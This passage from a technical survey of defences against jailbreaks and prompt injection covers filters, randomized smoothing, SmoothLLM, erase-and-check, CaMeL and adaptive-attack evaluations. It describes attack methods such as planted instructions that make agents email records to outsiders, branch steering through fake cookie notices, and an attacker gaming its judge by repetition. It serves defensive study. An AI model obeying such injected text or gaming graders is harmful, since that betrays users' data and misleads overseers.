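A developer can also accept that some new attacks will succeed and try to shorten the time for which they work. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues take one or a few examples of a new jailbreak, have a language model write many variations of it, and retrain an input filter on them. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, their best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of deliberately altered attacks by a factor of more than 15. The difference shows how much the protection depends on new attacks resembling earlier ones. The method can't help until someone notices the first successful attack, and an attacker who keeps it private may have a long time to use it. Sharma and colleagues recommend rapid response as an addition to their classifiers.

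Another design uses the transfer of attacks between models to detect them. A filter that reads only the prompt is fast but misses attacks whose purpose becomes clear only in the reply, while a filter that reads the reply has to wait for a large model to write it. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) propose having very small models, with 125 million to one billion parameters, first write several quick draft answers. An existing filter then reads the prompt with the drafts and decides whether to pass the prompt to the large model.

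Attacks developed against robust models often work on weaker ones, so a prompt that jailbreaks a large model will often make a small one produce harmful output too. Cai's group found that individual attacks transferred to small models at very different rates, but the share of unsafe drafts still separated malicious prompts from harmless ones.

Giving the filter the drafts reduced its rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% for GCG and AutoDAN, another automated jailbreak method, compared with giving it only the prompt. Compared with giving it the large model's full reply, the drafts reduced the rate by an average of 17.38% and cut the waiting time by 97.07% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%. But the standard deviations, 32.92% and 44.65%, are larger than the averages, so the benefit varied greatly between cases and may have been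 negative in some. The approach would also be weak against attacks that are too difficult for a small model to follow.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that it had automatically produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5, two of the strongest filters in use. The institute warns that better classifiers alone may not solve the problem, and recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of only judging each exchange individually. Banning accounts after repeated flags is a simple form of this, but the institute's researchers used accounts exempt from such bans. The institute also advises using several layers of defence, so that an attacker who defeats one must still get past the others. Anthropic and OpenAI received the results before publication,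 and both have developed specific countermeasures.

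## Defences that come with a guarantee

Testing a defence can show only that it stops the attacks the testers tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call defences judged by such tests "empirical" and point out that stronger attackers later broke many of them. A certified defence has a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated set can succeed, however much computation the attacker uses. The proof doesn't cover attacks outside that set, so the guarantee is useful only if the set includes the attacks people actually make.

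For images, the set usually contains every picture within a certain distance of the original. Cohen and colleagues measure distance with the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by about 8 steps each on an image file's 0-to-255 scale.

### Smoothing an image classifier with noise

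Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. The software makes many copies of an image x, adds random noise ε to each, and has f label them all. The most common label is the answer:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c)

The noise follows a normal distribution, and its standard deviation σ sets how strong it is.

An attacker can often find a single image that f gets wrong, but to fool g, the attacker must make f mislabel a large share of the noisy copies. If the attacker's change δ is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of x and x + δ are mostly alike, so f's labels can't differ much between the two groups.

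The guarantee comes from working out how badly the worst possible f could do. Suppose there are two classes, and f labels a share p_A of the noisy copies of x correctly. Of all the classifiers that fit this description, the one that suffers most from the change δ is a linear one whose boundary lies at right angles to δ. After the change, its share of correct labels is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The share stays above one half, and g stays correct, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more than two classes, p_B is the share of the runner-up, and g gives the same answer for every change smaller than

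R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. A change of size 0.5 could lower the share of correct labels from 90% to 61% at worst. A change of size 0.64 could lower it to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to networks of any size. It is also tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from p_A and p_B alone. In practice, the software has to estimate p_A from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all 100 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ is 0.5. With 1,000 copies, the radius is 1.23.

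The noise also hides part of the image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a classifier from Cohen's group was provably correct on 49% of photographs for any change smaller than 0.5, and its accuracy without an attack was 67%. For changes of up to 3.0, which need stronger noise, the best classifier was provably correct on 12% and had an accuracy of 44% without an attack.

### Random changes to text

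Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to jailbreaks in *SmoothLLM*. They had noticed that changing a small percentage of the characters in a GCG suffix often cuts its success rate by more than a factor of ten. SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge decides which replies are jailbreaks, and SmoothLLM returns a reply that matches the majority verdict.

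With more than six copies of the prompt and the best kind of random change, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to less than 1% on both. It was less effective against PAIR's readable prompts, only halving their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

The defence multiplies the computation needed for each request by N. It also makes the model less useful, because it adds typing errors to ordinary requests. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead proposes random changes that preserve the meaning, on the grounds that character changes can make a normal request impossible to understand.

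SmoothLLM has a certificate, but it depends on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if it fails whenever k or more of its characters change. From k, q and the lengths of the prompt and suffix, they calculate the probability α that a single altered copy does not jailbreak the model. The probability that the vote stops the attack is then

sum over t from N/2 to N of C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

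where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 0.8 and ten copies, the vote stops the attack 99.4% of the time, compared with 80% for one copy. But voting strengthens whichever side has the majority. If an attack survives most random changes, so that α is only 0.3, ten copies stop it just 15% of the time.

The proof for images limits only the size of the attacker's change. SmoothLLM's certificate instead assumes that a suffix fails once enough of its characters are changed, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who finds a suffix that survives those changes. Even ordinary GCG suffixes don't fully meet this condition. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) changed more and more characters of suffixes made for Llama 2, and the attack success rate declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. For one kind of random change, their fitted curve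 gives a rate of 4.4% after six changed characters and never goes below 1.3%.

A weaker, more realistic assumption is that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. A developer has to estimate ε by testing known attacks, so the result is a forecast for attacks like those tested and does not guarantee protection against every attacker.

Some defences for text can be proven to work without assuming that attacks are fragile. Suppose an attacker replaces 3 of a prompt's 100 tokens, and the software then shows the model copies of the prompt that each keep a random 20 tokens. About 51% of the copies contain none of the replaced tokens, so the attacker can affect at most the other 49%. If the model would have refused more than 99.2% of the copies of the original prompt, it must still refuse a majority of the copies of the altered one. This guarantee requires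 the model to recognise a harmful request almost every time with four fifths of the text missing, which is a serious limitation.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use this type of guarantee and train the model to cope with the missing text. On Llama 3, they cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for character-level methods. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a general way to calculate such guarantees for randomised defences. It treats the search for the worst input as a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable items that fit in a bag of limited size.

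### Erasing what the attacker added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which has a simpler proof. It needs a filter that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. The software checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased d tokens. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the software rejects the prompt.

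If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions that the defence checks is the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the defence rejects the attack, whatever the suffix contains. The defence's certified accuracy is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, and measuring this minimum requires no attacks.

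With Llama 2 as the filter, certified accuracy was 92% on AdvBench's harmful requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the purpose, reached 100% on 120 held-out requests. Without the erasure step that provides the guarantee, GCG could reduce DistilBERT's detection rate to zero with a suffix of only 12 tokens. With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version correctly accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version accepted 98%.

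Erase-and-check can certify longer suffixes than a majority vote over the same shortened prompts, which could cover at most d/2 tokens. The filter needs to recognise only one shortened prompt as harmful, because the method protects only against harmful prompts passing as safe. Kumar and colleagues saw no need to stop attackers from making safe prompts look harmful, since a user gains nothing by having a safe request rejected. That is reasonable for jailbreaks, but an outsider who plants text in an agent's data might well want to block the user's work.

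The number of checks grows quickly as the defence covers more kinds of addition. For a prompt of 40 tokens, the software runs 21 checks to cover any suffix of up to 20 tokens, and about 600 to cover a block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere. Covering six tokens scattered throughout the prompt takes about 4.6 million checks. In the researchers' tests, on prompts of at most 33 tokens, covering six scattered tokens took DistilBERT an average of 28 seconds per prompt. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check of a safe prompt independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would wrongly reject 2% of safe prompts and 600 would reject 45%.

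A faster version checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90% of GCG's suffixes in under 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it has no guarantee because it may skip the prompt with exactly the adversarial suffix removed.

### Rewording

These certificates cover a limited number of added or changed tokens, and an attacker can exceed that limit. PAIR and TAP rewrite the whole request, and people who write jailbreaks by hand often wrap it in a long story or an invented situation. Erase-and-check still searches the prompt for the original wording, but that wording is no longer there. Kumar's group leaves attacks that change the harmful request itself for future work.

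A larger limit wouldn't solve this. "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" becomes a different question if one word changes, so a defence that must treat both versions alike will get one of them wrong. Adding words can also make a request harmless. If erase-and-check's filter flags "How do I steal a car?", the defence must also reject "How do I steal a car in Grand Theft Auto?", which is about a video game. A useful certificate would have to cover all prompts with the same harmful meaning and no others, and nobody has a mathematical definition of that set.

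Erase-and-check is also little help against indirect injections, whose instructions are often harmless in themselves.

### Separating the plan from the data

An alternative is to assume that an injection may fool the model and design the surrounding software to limit the consequences. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", does this for agents. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind.

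Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023 uses two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its answers under labels, and the privileged model can pass on the labels without seeing the answers.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that the CaMeL paper found in this design. A user might ask the agent to send Bob a document, with Bob's address in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address, fetch the document and send it. But an attacker who can write in the notes may get the quarantined model to return a different address. The agent then follows the plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

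CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before the agent reads any outside data.
2. A custom interpreter, the software that runs the program, calls the tools in the planned order. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for it in a fixed format, such as an email address.
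3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these record where the value came from and who may read it. An address taken from the notes keeps the notes as its source.
4. Before each tool call, a security policy checks the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. A policy for email might allow known recipients and ask the user about any others.

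The first two steps provide control-flow integrity: untrusted text can change the values in the program but can't add a step to it, even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model's answers. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Changing the address leaves the plan intact, so the tags and policies deal with that attack.

Willison considers this the main advantage over training and filters. He argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

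### When agents give each other instructions

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, but many systems have one agent that passes parts of a task to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that such a system can be insecure even if every agent runs CaMeL. In their example, a user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a planted instruction to email the records to an outsider. The coordinating agent puts the summary into its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planner reads the planted instruction and adds the email to its program.

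The researchers use the term boundary laundering for untrusted data becoming a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another. They prove that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, if agents can include results from one call in the next. The proof shows only that at least one user request leaves the system vulnerable.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The receiving agent's planner reads the instructions but never sees the data, which the program can still use. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Tags travel with the data so that policies still work.

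To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 injection cases on each of five models.

| Attack success rate | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
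| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The average improvement comes almost entirely from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill's group warns that GPT-5.5's score may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark more than real immunity, since stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large competitions. The better reason to use CaMeL with a new model is its proof, which also covers attacks missing from the benchmark.

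With CaMeL in each agent, only about nine of the 4,745 attacks succeeded, and all of them used boundary laundering. This supports the researchers' account of the weakness, but also suggests that attacks rarely exploit it unless they are designed to. An attacker who knew how the agents passed messages could probably succeed more often.

### The cost of planning ahead

An ordinary agent can look at a result and decide what to do next, but a CaMeL agent has to plan for every possibility before it has read anything. It even needs to know in advance what format each tool's output will have. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, after removing 29 impossible tasks. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest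 models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

These losses are much larger than the "comparable" performance reported for AgentDojo would suggest, probably because AgentDojo's tasks are short and predictable. Most of the failures happened because the plan was fixed too early. In some, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the program carried on because the plan didn't include a check.

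Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for what might happen, such as a cookie notice appearing or a click failing. The average program had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It improved some small open models by up to 19%, so a detailed plan can also help a weak agent.

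Better planners should reduce these losses, but they can't remove them all. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the steps are in the untrusted text. The software must either let that text determine the plan, which gives up the guarantee, or refuse the task.

### What isolation leaves open

An attacker who can't add steps to a plan may still choose among the steps it contains. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan includes a step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this because a click, unlike sending an email, has no fixed meaning. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model. Neither check comes with a guarantee,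 and the researchers designed attacks to exploit the weaknesses of each.

False content can also do harm through the agent's answer alone, as in the earlier example of a hotel recommendation. A policy on tool calls can't prevent this.

Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries that people who must constantly approve actions will start agreeing to everything. Peters-Gill's and Foerster's groups both tested CaMeL without any policies, so their results provide little evidence about how well policies work in practice.

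The software may also fail to enforce the rules correctly. Suppose a program sets a value to "yes" if an email mentions a certain name. That value should carry the email's tag, because it reveals something about the email even though the program copied no text from it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind and that multi-CaMeL inherits the fault, although their proof assumes an interpreter that catches them all.

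Finally, CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and passes it straight to the privileged model. Isolation therefore gives no protection against a jailbreak, or against hostile text that an outsider has tricked the user into pasting into the request.

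## Measuring robustness against attackers who adapt

Only a few defences come with a proof of robustness. The evidence for the rest is that attacks on them failed, which means little if the attackers didn't try hard. Developers often replay a fixed list of old attacks, or run a standard algorithm such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and adapted their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

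### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Three of the defences rely on prompts. Spotlighting marks the untrusted data so that the model can tell it from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO adds a protective instruction found by optimisation. Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign rely on training. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a secret test. Data Sentinel checks whether a detector model can still repeat a hidden word after reading the data, and MELON runs the agent again on a different task to see whether it makes the same tool calls.

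All the attackers worked in a loop, in which they proposed a text, scored the result, kept the best attempts and revised them. They differed in who or what did the revising:

- The gradient attacker was GCG, which the researchers used only against RPO.
- The reinforcement learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It had five tries per session, saw the reply and a score after each, and learned from 32 sessions per case.
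- The search attacker had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite promising earlier attempts, while another model graded the results from 1 to 10. It could send the defended agent up to 800 queries per case.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers tested each defence only with attackers they expected to do well against it, on benchmarks similar to those its developers had used. The results are therefore not a ranking of the 12 defences.

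On harmful requests from HarmBench, the reinforcement learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. GCG reached 96% against RPO. The reinforcement learning attacker also succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker got past the detector and made the model do a different task from the one it had been given. The model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

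The researchers tested injections against agents on 80 cases from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and workspace environments. In the table below, the static attack is a standard AgentDojo injection template, and the adaptive attack is the search. The last column shows how many of the users' own tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
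|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search could hijack the model in three quarters of the cases. A developer who tested only with the static template would have concluded that the model was immune.

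Static and adaptive results differ most for Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injections. Its developers reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. When Nasr's group added Spotlighting to the same model, the static rate was 1% and the adaptive rate 99%. The low static rate is due in large part to the model, since the static template succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

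### How much of the increase comes from adapting

The static figures come from one template, while the search used up to 800 queries per case. The difference between the two columns therefore reflects more attempts as well as adaptation. Much of it would exist without any defence, since the search raised the success rate on plain Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 100%.

A fairer way to judge a defence is to compare the success rates of adaptive attacks with and without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the rate by only one percentage point and Prompt Sandwiching by five. PIGuard lowered it by 29 points, but the agent completed only about half as many of its users' tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that a filter like this would keep its advantage once tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

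The results on GPT-5 Mini are less bleak. Spotlighting cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than chance would explain in 80 cases, although results also vary between runs of the search. Nasr's group expects that a larger budget would produce high rates on this model too. They may well be right, but a defence that makes an attack take more queries still has some value against attackers with little time or money. Spotlighting added almost no queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the median successful search took 14 with it and 13 without, compared with 46 for PIGuard.

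The best evidence on what an attacker gains from knowing the defence comes from attacks on MELON. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON and in 95% with access to the paper and the implementation, so a persistent attacker usually didn't need that knowledge, although it helped.

The tests gave the attackers advantages that an outsider may lack. For example, the search had access to each filter's confidence score, while someone who plants text on a web page normally sees nothing. Nasr and colleagues defend this by saying that they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, and that security researchers usually assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. This assumption is reasonable for a defence that anyone can download, because the attacker can practise in private and use only the finished text on a victim.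 It is less realistic for a service whose operator would notice hundreds of failed attempts.

The researchers did not attack CaMeL, because its fixed plans would have made their attacks fail in most of the cases they had chosen.

### People compared with automated search

Each challenge in the competition combined a model, a user's task, an attacker's goal and sometimes a defence. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls but did not know that a defence might be present. They beat every challenge, and their successful attacks included 265 against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

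These counts don't show how easy each defence was to beat. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest working text on each challenge, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions. The success rates per submission are also erratic. On one Slack task, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, and 43.7% succeeded when it was defended by Spotlighting. Spotlighting probably did not make the model easier to attack. Different people may have attacked the two versions, or the same people may have used what they learned from one to attack the other.

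Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. But this compares one run of a program with many people, up to 500 in most scenarios. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The search would probably have succeeded more often with more runs. If each run had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, a second run would raise the success rate to 90% and a third to 97%. The real gain would be smaller, because a scenario that defeats one run is likely to be harder than average. The comparison shows that a defence can withstand an automated search and still fail against people, but it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program.

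### Success over repeated attempts

The same complication arises whenever a test allows several attempts. Gray Swan, the security company behind the public competitions, measured how often attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success would be

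1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ = 38% after 10 attempts

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ = 99% after 100 attempts

The prediction is close for 10 attempts and far too high for 100. The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty, as requests do in Best-of-N jailbreaking. If an attempt on scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the share of scenarios broken within N attempts is on average

S(N) = average over i of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

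When the pᵢ differ, this is lower than the figure for equal scenarios with the same average.

The measured rates could arise if 63% of the scenarios had a success rate of 7.5% per attempt and the other 37% couldn't be broken. The average success rate for one attempt would then be 4.7%, and the share of scenarios broken would be 34% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. This doesn't prove that any scenario was unbreakable, since a success rate of one in 100,000 would look the same after 100 attempts. Similar attempts would also make the success rate level off, because if one fails, the next is likely to fail too.

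Newer results show a similar gap. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes a Gray Swan benchmark on which a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 3.0% of the time, but the measured rate was 2.0%. Rounding can't quite explain the difference, because even 0.15% per attempt would give 2.2%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. Independent attempts would give 38% after 15 tries, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

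In one test, Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen while an attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If the successes had been spread evenly, the attacker would have had a 66% chance of breaking each scenario and would have broken about nine.

The rate per attempt and the rate per scenario therefore measure different things. Someone who wants to break into one particular system cares about that system's own pᵢ, which can't be recovered from an average. For someone who plants the same text on thousands of pages, the rate per attempt matters most, because they can succeed on the easy cases and ignore the hard ones.

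### Grading errors

Mistakes by the judge also build up over repeated attempts. Suppose a model resists every attack, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of the failed attacks as successes. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), which can make a perfectly robust model look weak.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that Anthropic and Gray Swan found grading errors in what appears to be the benchmark behind the Opus 4.5 rates above. The corrected rate for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts was 16.5%, down from the 63% first reported. Some of the difference may be due to the newer figure covering only indirect injections, as Anthropic had previously reported direct ones as well. The curve worked out above is based on the original grades, so it shouldn't be taken as the model's true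 level of robustness.

An automated attacker can also learn to exploit the judge. When Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker against StruQ, it learned to get high scores by repeating a string many times. Language models tend to continue a repetition, so these scores did not measure the strength of the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. Even in the human competition, where ordinary code checked the outcomes, they needed people to settle disputed results.

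### How useful a jailbroken answer is

A jailbreak can succeed and still produce a poor answer, because many jailbreaks disguise the request so heavily that the model has to spend effort understanding it. Cunningham's group found that one disguise more than halved Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test. If disguises always ruined the answer, a high success rate would matter less.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested whether such losses persist in stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, most of them about biology. The jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, expert testers and published papers. The questions stand in for dangerous ones and have known correct answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy without a judge to rate how harmful each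 reply was.

The accuracy lost to jailbreaking is reported as a share of the model's normal accuracy. A model that usually gets 60% of the questions right but only 40% when jailbroken has lost a third. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% (20.4 percentage points), and Claude Opus 4.6, using its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

Much of the difference comes from the jailbreaks that encode the request. In a sample of answers from three models, Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy was closely linked to whether the model had decoded the question correctly. The strongest model could decode some questions that the weakest couldn't, so greater capability removes the accidental protection that weaker models get from failing to decode a request.

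The loss also depends on the task. It averaged 12.0% across all the models on a benchmark that mostly tests recall and 21.8% on the one that needs the most reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost an average of 40%. The loss may therefore be larger on long projects than on single questions, although the agentic test used only some of the jailbreaks.

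Multiple-choice scores probably understate how much jailbreaks degrade a model's answers. With four options, a model that understood nothing would still get 25% right by guessing, so one that normally scores 60% could lose at most 58% of its accuracy. A written plan has no such minimum score. On the other hand, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for each answer and reported the best, which a real attacker without an answer key could not do reliably. Both issues make the exact percentages uncertain, but neither explains why the loss shrinks as models improve. Zhu's group advises developers not to count on jailbreaks to make a frontier model's answers much worse.

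### Published rates by interface

Companies now publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These rates vary with what the agent is doing. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one injection succeeded against two Claude models. Both models used extended thinking except where noted.

| Model and interface | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
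|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, screen | Adaptive | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, screen | Adaptive | 200 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.6, coding | Adaptive | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 5, coding | Adapted to earlier models | 200 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.6, browser | Adaptive | 10 | 2.06% | 0.77% (no thinking) |
| Opus 5, browser | Professional testers' attacks | 10 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

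In February 2026, a model could resist every attack while writing code but fail in most scenarios while operating a screen. A single attempt on Opus 4.6 through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards and 9.7% with them. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the test scenarios were simple and the agent could always find the injection. The rates for 200 attempts are also imprecise. They are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 scenarios, so an attack that succeeded in one more scenario would raise the rate by about seven percentage points.

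The strength of the attacker mattered as much as the interface. In the previous version of the screen test, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking was 0%. Anthropic then obtained a stronger attacker from Gray Swan, and the success rate against the same model after 200 attempts rose to 78.6%. The earlier test was also adaptive, but its 0% result did not mean the model was immune.

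The coding results may be misleading in a similar way. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in February, but in July the attacker broke Opus 4.8, a newer model, in 23 of 40 scenarios. Opus 4.8 may be less robust than Opus 4.6, but it is at least as likely that the attacker improved. For the July test, Anthropic optimised the attacker on earlier models and then used it on the latest ones. If Opus 4.8 was among those earlier models, Opus 5 could have done better partly because the attacker wasn't optimised against it.

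In the browser, the 0 of 129 result applies only to Opus 5 with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. One layer inspects what tools return and flags text that looks like an injected instruction, and another blocks tool calls that look dangerous. If each layer independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both. An adaptive attacker would look for attacks that both layers miss, so the layers' failures may not stay independent.

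Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when Opus 5 used extended thinking and 15 when it did not. A developer who builds an agent on the model alone should expect results closer to these. Some risk may also remain with auto mode. If the scenarios were a random sample, zero successes in 129 would mean that the true success rate is probably below 2.3%. Anthropic lists this test among its adaptive ones, but says that professional testers created the attacks and that they were already present in the environments. The testers may therefore not have revised them against Opus 5 itself.

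Attack success rates can vary as much between safeguards as between models. In an earlier test of Anthropic's browser extension, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones, according to the company's account of its prompt injection defences. Readers of a results table therefore need to know which safeguards were used, not only that some were on.

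### Comparing companies

The best comparison between companies comes from a static test. The benchmark on which Opus 5 scored 2.0% uses 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition with 28 new scenarios. The organisers chose attacks that had worked on many models. Within 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded at the following rates:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
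| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
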